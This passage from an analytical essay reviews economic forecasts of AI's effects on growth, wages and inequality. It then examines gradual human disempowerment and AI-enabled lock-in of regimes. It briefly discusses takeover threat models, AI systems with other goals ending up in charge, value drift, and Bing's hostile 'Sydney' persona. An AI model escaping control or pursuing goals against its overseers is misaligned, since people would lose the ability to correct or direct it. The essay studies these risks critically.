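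His evidence was also early, since a paper published in April 2024 could draw only on experiments with models that developers have since replaced several times. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put different inputs into the same formula in 2024 and got about 0.7 points a year, ten times his estimate, as MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* explains. *Miracle or Myth?*, a paper from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, gave 0.25 to 0.6 points. *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026) raises the upper figure to 0.9, using projections for 65 US industries. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) counts 42% of current jobs as potentially exposed, but this is a looser test than Acemoglu's, which includes only what firms will find profitable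 to automate within the decade.

Anthropic's *Estimating productivity gains* gave a higher figure, estimating that current models could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth. It based this on its own model's guesses about how much time AI saved on each task. The company halved the estimate after allowing for tasks at which the model fails, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*.

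These are all projections. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) found only small effects on aggregate productivity so far. Still, Acemoglu's original figure now looks too low as a forecast for the decade, since most later estimates are several times higher and models have improved greatly. Even the higher estimates are for a decade of faster but still ordinary growth.

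### What if some tasks still need people?

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones developed a model that lies between these extremes. In it, production consists of many tasks, and machines gradually take over more of them. No task can fully make up for a shortage of another, just as unlimited diagnoses can't make up for a shortage of nurses in a hospital. The three economists found that explosive growth is possible if AI automates every task, but that a few remaining human tasks could prevent it.

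Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, work out how strong this limit is. Suppose machines become infinitely productive at tasks that now account for a share q of spending, and nothing else changes. Output rises by the factor

(1/(1−q))^(σ/(1−σ))

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can replace another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential. Software is about 2% of the US economy, so if σ is 0.5, infinitely productive software would raise output by about 2%. Cognitive work earns perhaps a third of national income. Infinite productivity in all cognitive work would raise output by less than a fifth if σ is 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, but would more than triple output if σ is 0.75.

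A one-off gain in output can easily look like permanently faster growth. If output rose by a fifth within a year, statisticians would record 20% growth for that year, but growth could return to normal the next.

Jones and Tonetti estimate that 87% of the growth in total factor productivity in US private business between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened if firms had automated no new tasks after 1950. Machines improve at a given task faster than people do, so automating it keeps raising productivity for decades. They then projected growth under two scenarios. If AI continues the pattern of private business, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth passes 6% by 2030 and nears 10% by 2040, and output becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential task always needs people.

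In the slow version, people judging forecasts could not tell from a generation of growth figures whether machines will eventually do everything or 3% of tasks will always need people. The two economies follow indistinguishable paths for the next 75 years. Growth eventually becomes explosive if machines do everything, but if some tasks always need people, it is limited by how fast people improve, about 0.5% a year.

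The historical estimates rest on a weak measurement. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's research tool which tasks firms had automated in which years. If the true rate of automation were half what the tool reported, the minimum yearly advantage of machines over people in private business would shrink from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1. The paper is also preliminary. As of July 2026, its fastest case had growth of 13% by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). Bayesian Investor predicts at least 30% by then because he expects automation to come sooner than Jones and Tonetti assume.

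Charles Jones calls AI probably the most transformative technology of the modern era in a journal article that Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) summarises. But in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), he argues that the large gains will be delayed because growth accelerates only after machines have taken over the vast majority of bottleneck tasks. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, likewise accept that AI's abilities are exploding but call growth above 10% extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4% to 5% as a baseline and make no claim about 2080.

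Bottlenecks are a good reason to doubt that better AI models will produce explosive growth immediately, but a weaker reason to rule it out over 25 years, because σ is uncertain and nobody knows which tasks will be hard to automate. Filippucci and colleagues find that bottlenecks between industries matter little if customers can switch easily between products or if workers and capital can move to where they are needed.

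### A falling share and a falling wage

Total pay can rise while labour's share of output falls if output grows fast enough, as in the surveyed economists' forecasts for rapid AI progress. A forecast that labour's share will collapse therefore does not imply that wages will collapse.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme scenario in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. Growth rises to 15% a year, and labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%. Total pay would return to its original level once output had grown by a third, which takes a little over two years at that rate. But the scenario also leaves nearly one in five cognitive workers unemployed, and a recovery in total pay would do little for them.

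In the longer run, wages depend on how closely machines can replace people. Trammell and Korinek describe what happens if capital grows faster than population and inventors concentrate on improving machines. The table gives their results for automated production. In the last two rows, land and other natural resources are limited.

| How machines compare with people | Growth | Labour share | Wages |
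|---|---|---|---|
| Close but imperfect substitutes | Keeps accelerating | Falls to zero | Rise ever faster |
| Perfect substitutes | Keeps accelerating | Falls to zero | Stagnate |
| Close substitutes, limited resources | Settles at a higher rate | Falls to zero | May rise or fall |
| Perfect substitutes, limited resources | Settles at a higher rate | Falls to zero | Fall towards zero |

The labour share falls to zero in every row, but wages fall to zero in only one. If people still do some things a little better than machines, or differently, a huge supply of machines makes their work more valuable. This advantage disappears when machines are perfect substitutes for people. If land and energy are also limited, people and machines compete for them, and each extra machine makes labour worth less.

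Wages can also fall because investors move their capital. Suppose some firms use only robots and others employ people with tools. If robots become more efficient, investors buy more robots and fewer tools, so people have less to work with. In Trammell and Korinek's example, where tools have an exponent of one third in the production function, doubling the efficiency of robots cuts wages by 29% unless human work also becomes more productive.

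Wages could rise before AI makes them fall, so rising wages in the 2030s would not prove that wages were safe. While machines take over tasks gradually, workers move into the remaining ones and their wages rise, as they have for two centuries. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh found that wages then fall if automation outpaces the supply of machines. Too few tasks are left to occupy everyone, so some people go back to work that machines can also do and earn what a machine would cost.

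In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) assumes that computers can do all economically valuable work and divides that work into two kinds. Bottleneck work is essential for unhindered growth, and the economy eventually automates all of it. Supplementary work is not essential, so people may keep doing some of it. Pay for both kinds approaches the value of the computing power that could do the same work. If the computing power needed to replace an hour of a bookkeeper's time could earn $4 elsewhere, the hour would be worth about $4. Labour's share of income goes to zero because computing power keeps growing and the number of people doesn't.

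Restrepo's result differs from Jones and Tonetti's slow case mainly because he assumes machines can do the bottleneck work. Under that assumption, output would hardly drop if everyone stopped working, which is what his title refers to. The value of a $4 wage would depend on what it could buy.

People might still pay to have a human do some jobs. Korinek suggests childcare, sport, religious services and oversight of AI. Trammell and Korinek point out that cars replaced horses for most purposes, yet total spending on horses never fell close to zero. But they share Amodei's doubt that people could always move to other work, since machines with all human abilities could do the new jobs too.

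### What would make the change last?

Growth models are poor evidence that AI would change growth and wages permanently, because permanence is sometimes one of their assumptions. Jones and Tonetti, for instance, assume that once a task is automated, people never do it again. They consider this plausible over a decade or more, but it means their simulations can't test whether a society could return automated tasks to people.

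Economic incentives are one reason to expect the assumption to hold. If people banned machines from some kind of work, wages for that work would rise with the rest of the economy, and so would the profit from breaking or repealing the ban. Trammell and Korinek therefore think it would be very difficult to steer technology in labour's favour permanently. It may still be possible, since laws do keep some profitable practices rare.

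Concentrated ownership of capital could make the change harder to undo. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) revisit the economist Thomas Piketty's argument that inequality grows without end because the rich save more and earn better returns. They think he was wrong about the past, because returns fell and wages rose as the rich accumulated capital and it became less scarce. This correction disappears when machines no longer need workers.

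Suppose two families begin with equal wealth in the economy described earlier, where Y = AK, A is a third and 5% of capital wears out each year. One reinvests a quarter of what its capital produces, and its wealth grows by 3.3% a year. The other reinvests half, and its wealth grows by 11.7%. After 25 years the second family owns seven times as much as the first, which has almost no wages to help it catch up. Returns don't fall as the second family gets richer, so the gap keeps widening. Poor countries would face the same problem, because they have caught up with rich ones by putting cheap labour to better use.

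US income and wealth are already unequally distributed. The Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 for perfect equality to 1 when one person has everything, is 0.42 for income and 0.75 for wealth. Trammell and Patel put it well above 0.9 for shares in companies, of which the poorest half of households own about 1%. They think the coefficient for income might reach 0.95 after full automation, even if everyone saved equally and earned the same returns from then on. The highest income coefficient on record for any country is 0.63. But they don't say when full automation will arrive, and the compounding would take decades after that. A change that began in 2045 would still be at an early stage when the generation ended.

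Lost skills could prevent a return to human work. Firms that stop hiring beginners save money at first but later have no experienced staff. Fortune (2026) describes research by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson in which AI hit entry-level workers hardest, especially those aged 22 to 25 in highly exposed professions. That is evidence of fewer first jobs, but not yet evidence that a profession has lost the ability to train people. A 25-year-old who qualified in 2030 could still teach in 2070, and books, recordings and AI tutors might preserve much of the knowledge. Crafts learned mainly by working beside someone else seem more at risk.

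Dependence may be harder to escape than lost skills. If labour earned only 2% of income in an economy like Restrepo's, switching off the machines would leave at most 2% of output, and probably less if people had forgotten how to do the essential work. Jones adds that bottlenecks may increase the danger as well as slow the benefits, because damage to one essential step can stop the whole process. A country in this position could switch to another supplier's AI, if one existed, but it could hardly go back to doing without AI, much as no country can now give up electricity.

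### Could taxes undo it?

Taxes can change who receives the income, though they can't make labour scarce again. Protecting people from poverty would probably be easier than limiting inequality. If the economy grew 16-fold in 25 years and 5% of income came from natural resources, taxing away that 5% would raise about 80% of the country's initial annual output. If the government paid this out equally, most people would live better than they do now, but the richest could still pull further and further ahead.

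Trammell and Patel propose limiting inequality itself with a steeply progressive tax on capital, preferably a worldwide one. They also favour heavy taxes on large inheritances, which would probably discourage saving less than a capital tax would. Redistribution would become easier in one respect, because the state would no longer need to let people keep large incomes to make them work hard. But it would slow growth more than it does today, because investment drives growth directly when Y = AK. If a tax cut investment from 25% to 20% of output in the 11.7% example, growth would drop to 8.3% for as long as the tax lasted. In today's economy, the same drop in investment would lower the level of output but leave long-run growth roughly unchanged.

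Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, responds to the essay's two main claims, that labour's share will go to zero and that only a global capital tax can then prevent extreme inequality. He found the reasoning hard to follow because it mixes separate questions, such as how easily machines replace workers and who really bears a tax. Zvi, in *Dos Capital*, complains that economic arguments about AI often rest on unstated key assumptions, some of them false or even absurd. A reader's comment under the essay pointed to one possible example, the assumption that people rather than AI systems would still own the capital.

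Trammell and Patel have since qualified the claim about taxes. They now say that only redistributing capital can limit inequality in wealth and pre-tax income, while a consumption tax could equalise what people have after tax. A flat consumption tax with the revenue paid out in equal amounts would not discourage saving, but it would let ownership go on concentrating and leave most people dependent on a payment that a later government could stop. This policy may be enough for someone who cares about living standards, but it will not be enough for someone who cares about who controls the economy.

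Either tax requires a state that can still collect it, so the result depends partly on whether voters keep their influence once their work matters less. It also depends on other countries. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal capital in two countries. When the first raises its tax, all new investment goes to the second. If the investor earns 5% a year and reinvests everything, the second country will have twice as much of the capital as the first after about a decade. At 100% a year, this takes less than a year. A country that attracts capital this quickly might soon outgrow all the others combined, and they could then do little to force it to join a common tax.

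## How could people lose influence over institutions step by step?

Governments could tax the income from machines and share it out, but only if they still had reason to. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that those reasons may fade. In their account, people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small decisions to use AI, each sensible to the person making it. This could happen without any AI system seeking power or anyone planning a takeover. They think this gradual disempowerment could become effectively irreversible.

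They make six claims:

1. Large social systems such as governments and markets serve people fairly well today, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep these systems in line explicitly, by voting or choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems can't run without human work and thought.
3. If the systems need people less, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
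4. Where the systems already reward things that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so trouble in one can spread. Companies can use their wealth to change laws, for example, and the new laws can make them wealthier.
6. If several systems drift at once, people will probably end up unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps unable even to keep themselves alive.

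A forum post, *preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, objects that institutions may serve people less well today than the argument assumes, in which case the rest of the argument needs re-examining. But Kulveit and colleagues say only that institutions satisfy people to some degree, which is enough for their argument. People who have little influence now would, however, have less to lose.

### Influence through work

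People exercise explicit control over institutions on purpose, for instance when they vote, strike or boycott a company. They can also have implicit control without intending to. For example, a government that wants a productive economy and a loyal army has reason to build schools and look after soldiers' families, even if it never holds an election. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that implicit control may matter more, and that people overlook it because no society has ever been without it.

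Household spending makes up about 70% of US output, and most households can spend because someone in them works. Companies therefore grow the coffee and build the houses that workers want to buy. If machines did the work, workers would have less to spend and strikes would do less damage.

Kulveit and colleagues think of culture as a competition between ideas. An idea that ruined the people who held it has usually died out with their community. If AI systems wrote, recommended and passed on most of what people read, a harmful idea could survive without a healthy community to sustain it. Their early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Reports about Sydney entered the training data of later models, and some models from other companies now behave the same way after a few lines of prompting. However, Sydney did little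 harm, and people spread much of the material about it themselves by posting online.

The state depends on people to pay taxes and to serve as soldiers, police officers, officials and judges. A soldier can refuse to fire on a crowd, and an official can interpret a harsh rule leniently. Automated weapons and software that replace them might not allow such refusal or leniency.

### What happens when governments stop living on wages?

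The clearest way AI could lead to a loss of political influence is through taxes. Suppose a country has an income of 100, of which 60 is wages taxed at 30% and 40 is capital income taxed at 20%. The government collects 26, 69% of it from wages. AI then doubles the country's income to 200, while total wages fall to 40. At the same tax rates, the government now collects 44, only 27% of it from wages.

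This government could replace all the take-home pay that workers had lost and still have more money than before. While citizens came to depend more on its payments, the government would depend less on them as workers, because it would lose much less revenue than it used to if they were ill, badly educated or on strike.

Kulveit and colleagues compare this with rentier states, which live mainly on income such as oil revenue. Rulers of these states need little tax from citizens and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. *Position* (2026), which proposes taxing AI use before governments lose interest in doing so, gives Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as examples and says that most citizens of such states live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where the state provides for citizens fairly well but gives them little say.

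Norway also earns a great deal from oil and has remained a democracy. It was already a democracy when it found the oil, as many countries would be when they began to live on AI profits, so the comparison with the Gulf may exaggerate the danger. But Norway still needs its people's work, so it can't show what happens to a democracy that doesn't. Pensioners are a limited example for the same reason. Politicians court them for their votes although they earn no wages, but they live in countries that need almost everyone else to work. The tax argument gives a good reason to expect governments to become less responsive, but it doesn't show that votes would stop counting.

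### Why would people hand over the work?

Kulveit and colleagues name four pressures on firms to adopt AI. The first is competition, since a firm that requires human approval for every decision may lose to a faster rival that doesn't. The second is that AI is easier to scale than human labor, because a company can copy a trained system for the price of computing power, while a skilled person takes years to train. The third is a gap in governance. Firms that employ people have to respect minimum wages and safety rules and pay social contributions, but few comparable duties apply to AI. The fourth is that people and firms stop investing in skills they expect machines to take over, which makes the machines more necessary when they arrive.

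Legislators could narrow the gaps in governance fairly easily by taxing AI or regulating it more strictly. Disinvestment is harder to stop because the mere expectation that AI will replace human workers can cause it. If students avoid translation courses because they expect AI to replace translators, there will be fewer translators even if the students are wrong.

People could end up relatively or absolutely disempowered. In the relative case, they stay well off or grow richer but have a shrinking say in what the economy and the state do. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to Indigenous cultures in North America, which in some ways produce more art and reach more people than ever but remain marginal in the countries around them. In the absolute case, people struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Rising incomes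 would be evidence against absolute disempowerment but wouldn't help us judge whether relative disempowerment was happening.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, argues that humans probably wouldn't all lose power. Some people would still own the capital, and AI could invest it for them. If AI systems reliably did what their owners wanted, a small group would more likely end up with enormous power. The notes estimate that all humans losing power despite such AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals.

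One of the paper's authors replied that a formal claim to income is different from control over it. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in how the government spends it. The reply shows that owners could lose control, though not that they would. Whether owners keep control may matter little to most people, since they would have little influence in either case.

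### Why might one institution fail to rescue another?

In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, Kulveit describes how conversations about the argument tend to go. When people hear that workers may lose economic power, they answer that the state will redistribute income. When he points out that the state may also need people less, they appeal to democratic culture, and when he questions culture, they return to economics or government. Each answer is reasonable by itself but relies on an institution under the same pressure.

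Relying on the state to protect people from AI's economic and cultural effects can also reduce their influence over the state. If the state supports everyone, it gains leverage over citizens who can no longer support themselves. Regulating AI-made culture to protect people from manipulation gives the state power over what they read before they vote.

These links could also work in people's favour. Voters could back laws that protect jobs, and workers with secure jobs could defend the vote. Whether losing influence over one institution leads people to lose it over the others depends on whether all of them come to need people less at about the same time. A country might instead automate its offices decades before its courts or army.

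### When would the loss become irreversible?

Most of the argument describes a weakening of influence that people could still reverse. The loss could become permanent if people wanted their influence back but had nothing left to withhold that institutions need. Kulveit and colleagues come closest to describing this situation when they discuss revolt. Rulers have always had to fear an uprising, partly because the police might refuse to put it down. A state with automated surveillance and weapons might detect unrest early and suppress it without needing anyone's consent.

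The paper assumes this step without proving it. It says that an advanced state might be able to do these things, and it lists the thresholds beyond which human influence is critically compromised as a question for future research. Yet its summary says that the disempowerment "would be global and permanent", when its arguments give much better support for saying that it could be.

Even brutal regimes needed people to work and fight, so they tended to fail if they neglected people too badly. Automation could remove that need. But people have also regained power because rulers split, foreign governments helped them, or someone in charge decided to reform. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as people losing their influence and also, permanently, every realistic means of restoring it. If a few owners or officials still controlled the AI, they would have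 the means to give power back, so the change would last only as long as they and their successors chose not to.

Skill is another means of restoring influence, and people who have delegated their work for decades may lose it. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, model this with human skill H and the share of work delegated to AI, D, both between 0 and 1:

rate of change of H = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

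In the model, people learn through practice at a rate set by α and forget at a rate set by β. A small constant, ε = 0.01, lets them learn a little even when they start with no skill. Park and colleagues conclude that once skill has collapsed, even removing the AI would not restore it on any practical timescale, because recovery would take 1/(αε), or 100/α.

The model's own equation implies a much faster recovery. Without AI, D is zero, and skill grows faster as people regain it, so it climbs from nothing to half its maximum in about 4.6/α. In the model, people stay dependent mainly because they keep delegating to an AI that is better than they are. This dependence can still last a long time, but a society could end it by restricting the AI, if it had the power to.

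The evidence behind the model also concerns loss more than recovery. In one of the studies it draws on, experienced doctors detected 21% fewer precancerous growths when they worked without AI after 12 weeks of using it. Park and colleagues also fit the equation to mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. They treated internet use as a proxy for delegation, but hardly any pupils were delegating work to AI in those years.

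Kulveit and colleagues attach no date or probability to their own argument. They quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who sees a 50% chance that humanity will gradually cede control to AI in a way that leads to extinction. He places 40 of those 50 percentage points between 2030 and 2040. This is one person's estimate, and it doesn't supply the missing step.

### Could small harms end in collapse?

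In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) also describes small changes that add up, but in her account a series of AI-related disruptions weakens society's ability to recover until some event triggers an irreversible collapse.

Her example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth, and fabricated media have made sensible public debate almost impossible. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash and riots break out. Governments are too divided and distrusted to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

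Kulveit and colleagues describe nearly the opposite outcome, in which power stations and markets may run better than ever but serve people less and less. The warning signs would therefore differ, because societies should take longer to recover from each shock if Kasirzadeh is right, while gradual disempowerment could happen during decades of steady growth.

The case for permanence is weak here too. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects, and answers that the modern world is far more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed. The pandemic's shock did spread fast, but most economies recovered within a few years. She also leaves others to work out where the critical thresholds lie. A collapse might even restore some of people's influence, because a society without electricity for its data centres would need human labour again.

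### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both accounts treat society as passive. In his reading, all their feedback loops reinforce the danger. He expects people to interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 Hollywood writers went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI. Many of the workers whom AI threatens are highly skilled, so they may organise better than the machine-breakers did.

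He also expects countries to diverge. The European Union has stronger job protection and social security than the United States, which may help it absorb job losses, and China's Communist Party can control how companies deploy AI. Some countries might slide into disempowerment while others restrict AI or break into open conflict. Fear of future AI alone could redirect its development before the technology arrives. Jedlička calls this turning point the social singularity.

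This criticism is partly unfair, because Kasirzadeh includes riots, wars and rival blocs led by the United States and China. But in her scenario conflict only speeds up the collapse, so Jedlička is right that she gives little attention to successful resistance. Kulveit and colleagues discuss strikes, boycotts and revolts, but mostly to explain why they would lose their effectiveness.

That explanation is the best reply to him. People need leverage to resist, and they would be losing it. Hollywood's writers could bargain in 2023 because the studios needed scripts. If AI wrote scripts that audiences liked just as much, a strike would save the studios wages without hurting them. Jedlička himself says that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived.

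But that reply applies only to late resistance. People still have most of their leverage today, and a slow process gives them time to see what is happening, as *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* points out. The dispute is therefore largely about when people would resist. If wages rise before they fall, as in Korinek and Suh's model, people will have the least reason to resist while they are best able to. They might still act on expectations, as Jedlička predicts, but it is harder to organise a movement against a future loss than against a pay cut.

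Kulveit and colleagues accept that a country could protect human influence by limiting AI, but they fear such a country would fall behind those that didn't. The strongest economies might then be in countries whose people had the least power. People would lose influence worldwide only if those countries could also force or tempt the others to follow, which the paper doesn't establish.

David Duvenaud and his co-authors don't appear to have published a response to Jedlička. In an earlier interview with Wiblin, Duvenaud offered English kings as a historical precedent, saying they once held absolute power and ended up as figureheads with little freedom to act. A commenter on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objected that this was hardly a quiet process, since Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, and James II lost his throne. The objection supports Jedlička on the likelihood of conflict,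 but it is less reassuring about the outcome, because the kings resisted and, apart from a restoration under tighter limits, lost.

Jedlička concedes that failed revolts in general can strengthen the existing order and may set a society's path permanently. He also accepts that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest suddenly interrupted them.

### What could be measured?

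The share of public revenue that comes from wages would be a useful first indicator. In the example above, it fell from 69% to 27%. Statisticians would have to decide how to count sales taxes, which people pay partly out of wages, and governments might change tax rates for reasons unrelated to AI. Still, a large fall across many countries would show that the first part of the chain was under way.

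Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, how much AI systems spend without supervision, and AI's share of GDP, counted separately from labour and capital. For culture, they would measure how much widely read or watched material is made by people. For politics, they propose tracking the complexity of laws and AI's role in courts, policymaking and security.

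Decisions made without a person are hard to count. A benefits officer who approves 300 AI recommendations a day has formally made 300 decisions, even if the officer barely reviewed them. Recording how often officers overrule the AI, and whether those decisions are carried out, would be more informative.

A few projects have tried to measure related things. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for signs of disempowerment in real conversations with AI models, such as people acting on values that aren't their own. It treats gradual disempowerment as a more permanent and structural problem, so its findings concern individual users more than institutions. Another project, *ai amplified democratic backsliding an exploration*, collected 29 indicators specific to AI and 88 on the general health of democracy to assess how exposed different states are. It looks for early triggers because the damage may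 be harder to reverse later. But a state can be exposed without its people having lost influence, and because three-quarters of the indicators are not specific to AI, a country could score badly because of long-standing political problems.

Two RAND researchers have proposed a more direct test of whether a loss of influence would be permanent. Benjamin Boudreaux wondered how people would notice that they were losing their ability to shape the future, according to RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026). *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) recommends recording over time how many members of the groups that make important decisions are human. It also recommends that organisations check whether they could restore human decision-making if they had to. A tax office, for example, could process a sample of returns without AI every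 year. If the work took two weeks in 2030 and staff could no longer finish it in 2040, the office would have lost its ability to go back to working without AI, and figures for GDP and tax revenue would not have shown the loss.

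## How could a regime or a set of values become permanent?

Gradual disempowerment can happen without anyone planning it, but a ruler or a party could also use AI deliberately to make its power or its values last. Many have tried this without AI and failed. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AI could remove most of the causes of these failures.

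Foreign armies have ended many regimes, including Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich", which lasted 12 years. The example of other countries can also weaken a regime from within. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system because people in freer countries were visibly richer and happier.

Rulers also die, and their successors may change course. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill gives the example of 16th-century England. Mary I made Catholic worship compulsory and burned Protestants at the stake, then her successor, Elizabeth I, outlawed the Mass and executed scores of Catholics. But death may matter less than this example suggests. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg in which the average dictator would rule only about four years longer if people didn't age, presumably because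 most lose power in other ways.

Most authoritarian leaders lose power to insiders, for example in a coup, according to *Digital Repression Beyond the Masses* (Yoo and Moon, 2025). A regime can survive the fall of its leader, so the figures for regimes are different. *Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020) reports that coups ended about a third of the 198 dictatorships that fell between 1946 and 2000, and protests 16%. Of those that fell between 2001 and 2017, coups ended about 9% and protests 23%. In both coups and protests, a ruler's fate often depends on whether soldiers and police obey.

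Beliefs change as people pass them on, and inventions can help new beliefs spread, as the printing press did with Protestantism. Writing slows this drift, but nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they would have thought of a modern dilemma.

Permanently destroying a set of values is easier than permanently enforcing one, because nobody has to stay in power once the values are gone. In 1209 Pope Innocent III began a crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. The crusade killed about 200,000 of them, and Catharism had disappeared from Europe by 1350.

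### How could an institution stop changing?

Finnveden and colleagues assume that AI can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. They ask whether an institution running on such AI could pursue the same goals for millions of years.

To last forever, an institution would have to store its goals without error. Computers can keep many copies of a file and use the intact ones to repair the rest. Suppose three copies of a digit each have an independent 1% chance of damage. A majority vote gives the wrong answer only if at least two copies fail, which happens about 0.03% of the time. With five copies, the figure is about 0.001%. But an earthquake could destroy every copy in one data centre, so the institution would keep copies in many parts of the world and replace any it lost.

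A court may face cases that a constitution's writers never imagined, and even a perfect copy of the text won't settle them. The institution could therefore store an AI system that had learned the founders' views in detail, and start a fresh copy whenever a hard case came up. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton, instead of the Supreme Court, what the US Constitution means.

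AI systems would also do the work of soldiers, police and officials. They wouldn't grow old, and if they had the institution's goals, they wouldn't join a coup or refuse an order. But they would have to keep learning about the world, and this might change their goals, a problem known as value drift.

Finnveden and colleagues suggest several defences against drift. The institution could regularly reset its AI systems to an earlier, tested state. Before an important decision, it could start several copies of the original system, brief each one differently and see whether they agreed. Systems that had learned little could supervise those that had learned a lot. If a particular argument kept causing drift, the institution could keep its systems away from it. At the extreme, it could halt philosophy and technological progress and survive in a stagnant society.

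The institution would also have to stop people from overthrowing it. As an upper limit on the surveillance needed, the report considers one AI system watching each person around the clock. In 2022, renting about as much computing power as a human brain uses cost roughly $10 an hour, or $88,000 a year. The price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade, so after one such decade, watching a person all year would cost about $300 to $15,000. Much less surveillance might be enough, since the institution would mainly need to prevent people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power, or leaving for space.

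All of this depends on AI that reliably pursues the goals it is given, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee that. According to *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025), AI will therefore make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. A government can't threaten an autonomous AI system into obedience, and the system might break the law or undermine the regime. Citizens who lost their jobs to AI would also become more disaffected.

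The defences against drift answer part of this objection. A government wouldn't need threats if it could inspect and reset its AI systems. Finnveden and colleagues add that human-level systems would be enough, and that an institution without rivals could use slow and expensive methods of checking them, because it could ban any AI that was faster but less reliable. Disaffected citizens would also have little power over a state that didn't need their work.

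But this answer works only if the regime already dominates the world. Until then, it has to compete with countries that may use faster and less thoroughly tested AI, so it can't risk being slow. It could rely on people to gain dominance and build reliable AI afterwards, but then people could still desert it at the most important moment. Finnveden and colleagues expect that if control over AI failed completely, AI systems with other goals would end up in charge. Humanity might then lose power permanently, but the regime would have failed.

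Their claim about millions of years also assumes that a large majority of the world's economic and military powers set up the institution and let it defend itself. They worry less about natural disasters, because asteroids and volcanic eruptions do global damage mainly by blocking sunlight, and machines can run on nuclear power instead. They are more confident about storing goals and preventing disruption than about keeping AI systems true to those goals.

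A permanent institution could still allow change, for instance by protecting democratic voting and letting voters change everything else. A forecast of permanent institutions therefore doesn't imply permanent tyranny.

### Could rulers start before they had the technology?

MacAskill thinks rulers could begin to entrench themselves before they knew how to stay in power permanently. A world government might be able to hold power for 10 years and use that time to find a way to hold it for 20 more, then another 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If he is right, the point of no return could come well before anyone could build a permanent institution.

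Whether such a government would ever fall depends on how quickly its risk of falling declined. If it had a 10% chance of falling at each step, it would have a 35% chance of completing ten steps, which would take more than 10,000 years, but it would fall eventually. If the chance halved with every step, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, it would have about an 81% chance of never falling. MacAskill gives reasons to expect the risk to decline but doesn't estimate how fast.

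A regime might become permanent if its ruler could live indefinitely. In one scenario, Stalin uploads his mind, or trains an AI to imitate him, and fills the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Sandberg's figure of four extra years suggests that a long life alone would do little to help a dictator. Copies in the army would help much more, because they would remove the usual source of coups.

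Most new minds may also be artificial, and their makers could choose what these minds want. A dictator could design subjects who all supported the regime, and then wouldn't need to watch them. Free societies could make their own values permanent by mistake if they gave every new mind the moral views of the day. If moral progress comes partly from young people disagreeing with their elders, it might then stop without anyone having seized power.

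In many of these cases, somebody could still change course but wouldn't want to. Under Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's definition, such changes would be practically irreversible as long as nobody else had the means to reverse them. MacAskill looks for effects that might easily not have happened, that last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and that make the future predictably better or worse. These criteria roughly match the three measures in his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*: contingency, persistence and significance. The QWERTY keyboard layout, for example, is contingent and has persisted for well over a century, but it has little significance.

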